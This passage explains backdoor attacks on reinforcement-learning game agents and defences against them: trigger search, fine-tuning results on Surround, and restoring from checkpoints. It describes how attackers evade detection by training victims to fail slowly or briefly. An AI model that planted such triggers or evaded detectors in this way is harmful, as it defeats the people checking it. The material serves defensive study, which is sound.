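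The pause makes the damage easier to see because, after the trigger, a BackdooRL victim keeps taking actions that make it lose, even against an opponent that does nothing.

Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each game and type of robot, and identified all of them correctly. But individual searches often failed, and in the hardest case only 11.6% found a trigger. They report that three searches per agent were enough, but at a success rate of 11.6%, three independent searches would find a trigger only about 31% of the time, and reaching 95% would take about 25 searches. A defender should therefore plan for more than three searches. A full search took around six hours on one graphics card.

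The triggers that Guo and colleagues found often differed from the real ones but still set off the backdoor, which made them useful for repair. The researchers took games in which the victim had failed, replaced its bad moves with better ones, and trained it to imitate the corrected games alongside normal ones. The repaired victims' win rate was at least 3% higher than that of victims retrained only on normal games.

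The method is right about what a trigger can be, but it assumes that a triggered victim visibly collapses. Liu and colleagues' victims make only four bad moves before returning to normal play, and a stationary opponent can't take advantage of those moves.

In the four-legged race, Guo and colleagues set the threshold for an abnormal reward by playing 500 games against an opponent that does nothing. If the trigger is four no-ops, that opponent plays it constantly, so the baseline already includes the damage the trigger causes. A defender adapting the method to Atari should set the threshold with active opponents and look for unusual responses as well as low rewards.

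An attacker who knows about the search can also train the victim to fail more slowly. This evaded detection in all four games Guo and colleagues tried, but in three of them the trigger then harmed the victim little more than normal play did. Newer defences such as *PolicyGuard* (2026) and *BehaviorGuard* work while the agent is in use, but Liu and colleagues tested only fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning or starting again

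They fine-tuned a backdoored victim in Surround by having it play normal opponents:

| Extra training steps | Triggers that worked | Return without triggers | Return with triggers in 30% of play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 83.2% | 9.0 | 0.7 |
| 64,000 | 78.5% | 9.5 | 1.3 |
| 89,600 | 72.3% | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| 102,400 | 69.7% | 9.5 | 2.3 |
| 128,000 | 69.5% | 9.4 | 3.1 |

Even after 128,000 steps, the trigger still cut the victim's return from 9.4 to 3.1. Trigger success fell mostly before 90,000 steps, then nearly levelled off. As with BackdooRL, normal opponents probably play the trigger too rarely to correct the victim's response to it.

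But this test was short. Clean games of Surround averaged about 1,240 steps, so the victim played only about 100 extra games. Much longer fine-tuning might work better. Fine-tuning against an opponent that plays the trigger and then punishes the response might also work better, but the developer would have to find the trigger first.

If the developer saved a copy of the victim from before the suspect joined, the most reliable repair is to resume training from that copy without the suspect. Deleting only the suspect's games from the log isn't enough, because the victim's later games with honest partners also reflect what it learned from the suspect. Some learners, such as DQN, reuse stored experience, so the developer also has to clear the replay buffer or restore it to its state before the suspect joined.

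When several learners share the environment, restoring one may fail. In the game where all five learners had learned to go right, a single learner reset to go left would relearn the bad policy from the others, even if a normal peer replaced the attacker. If the developer resets two learners together, each earns 1 by staying left and would earn −1 by switching back. The other three now earn −3 by going right and would earn 3 by going left, so the whole group recovers.
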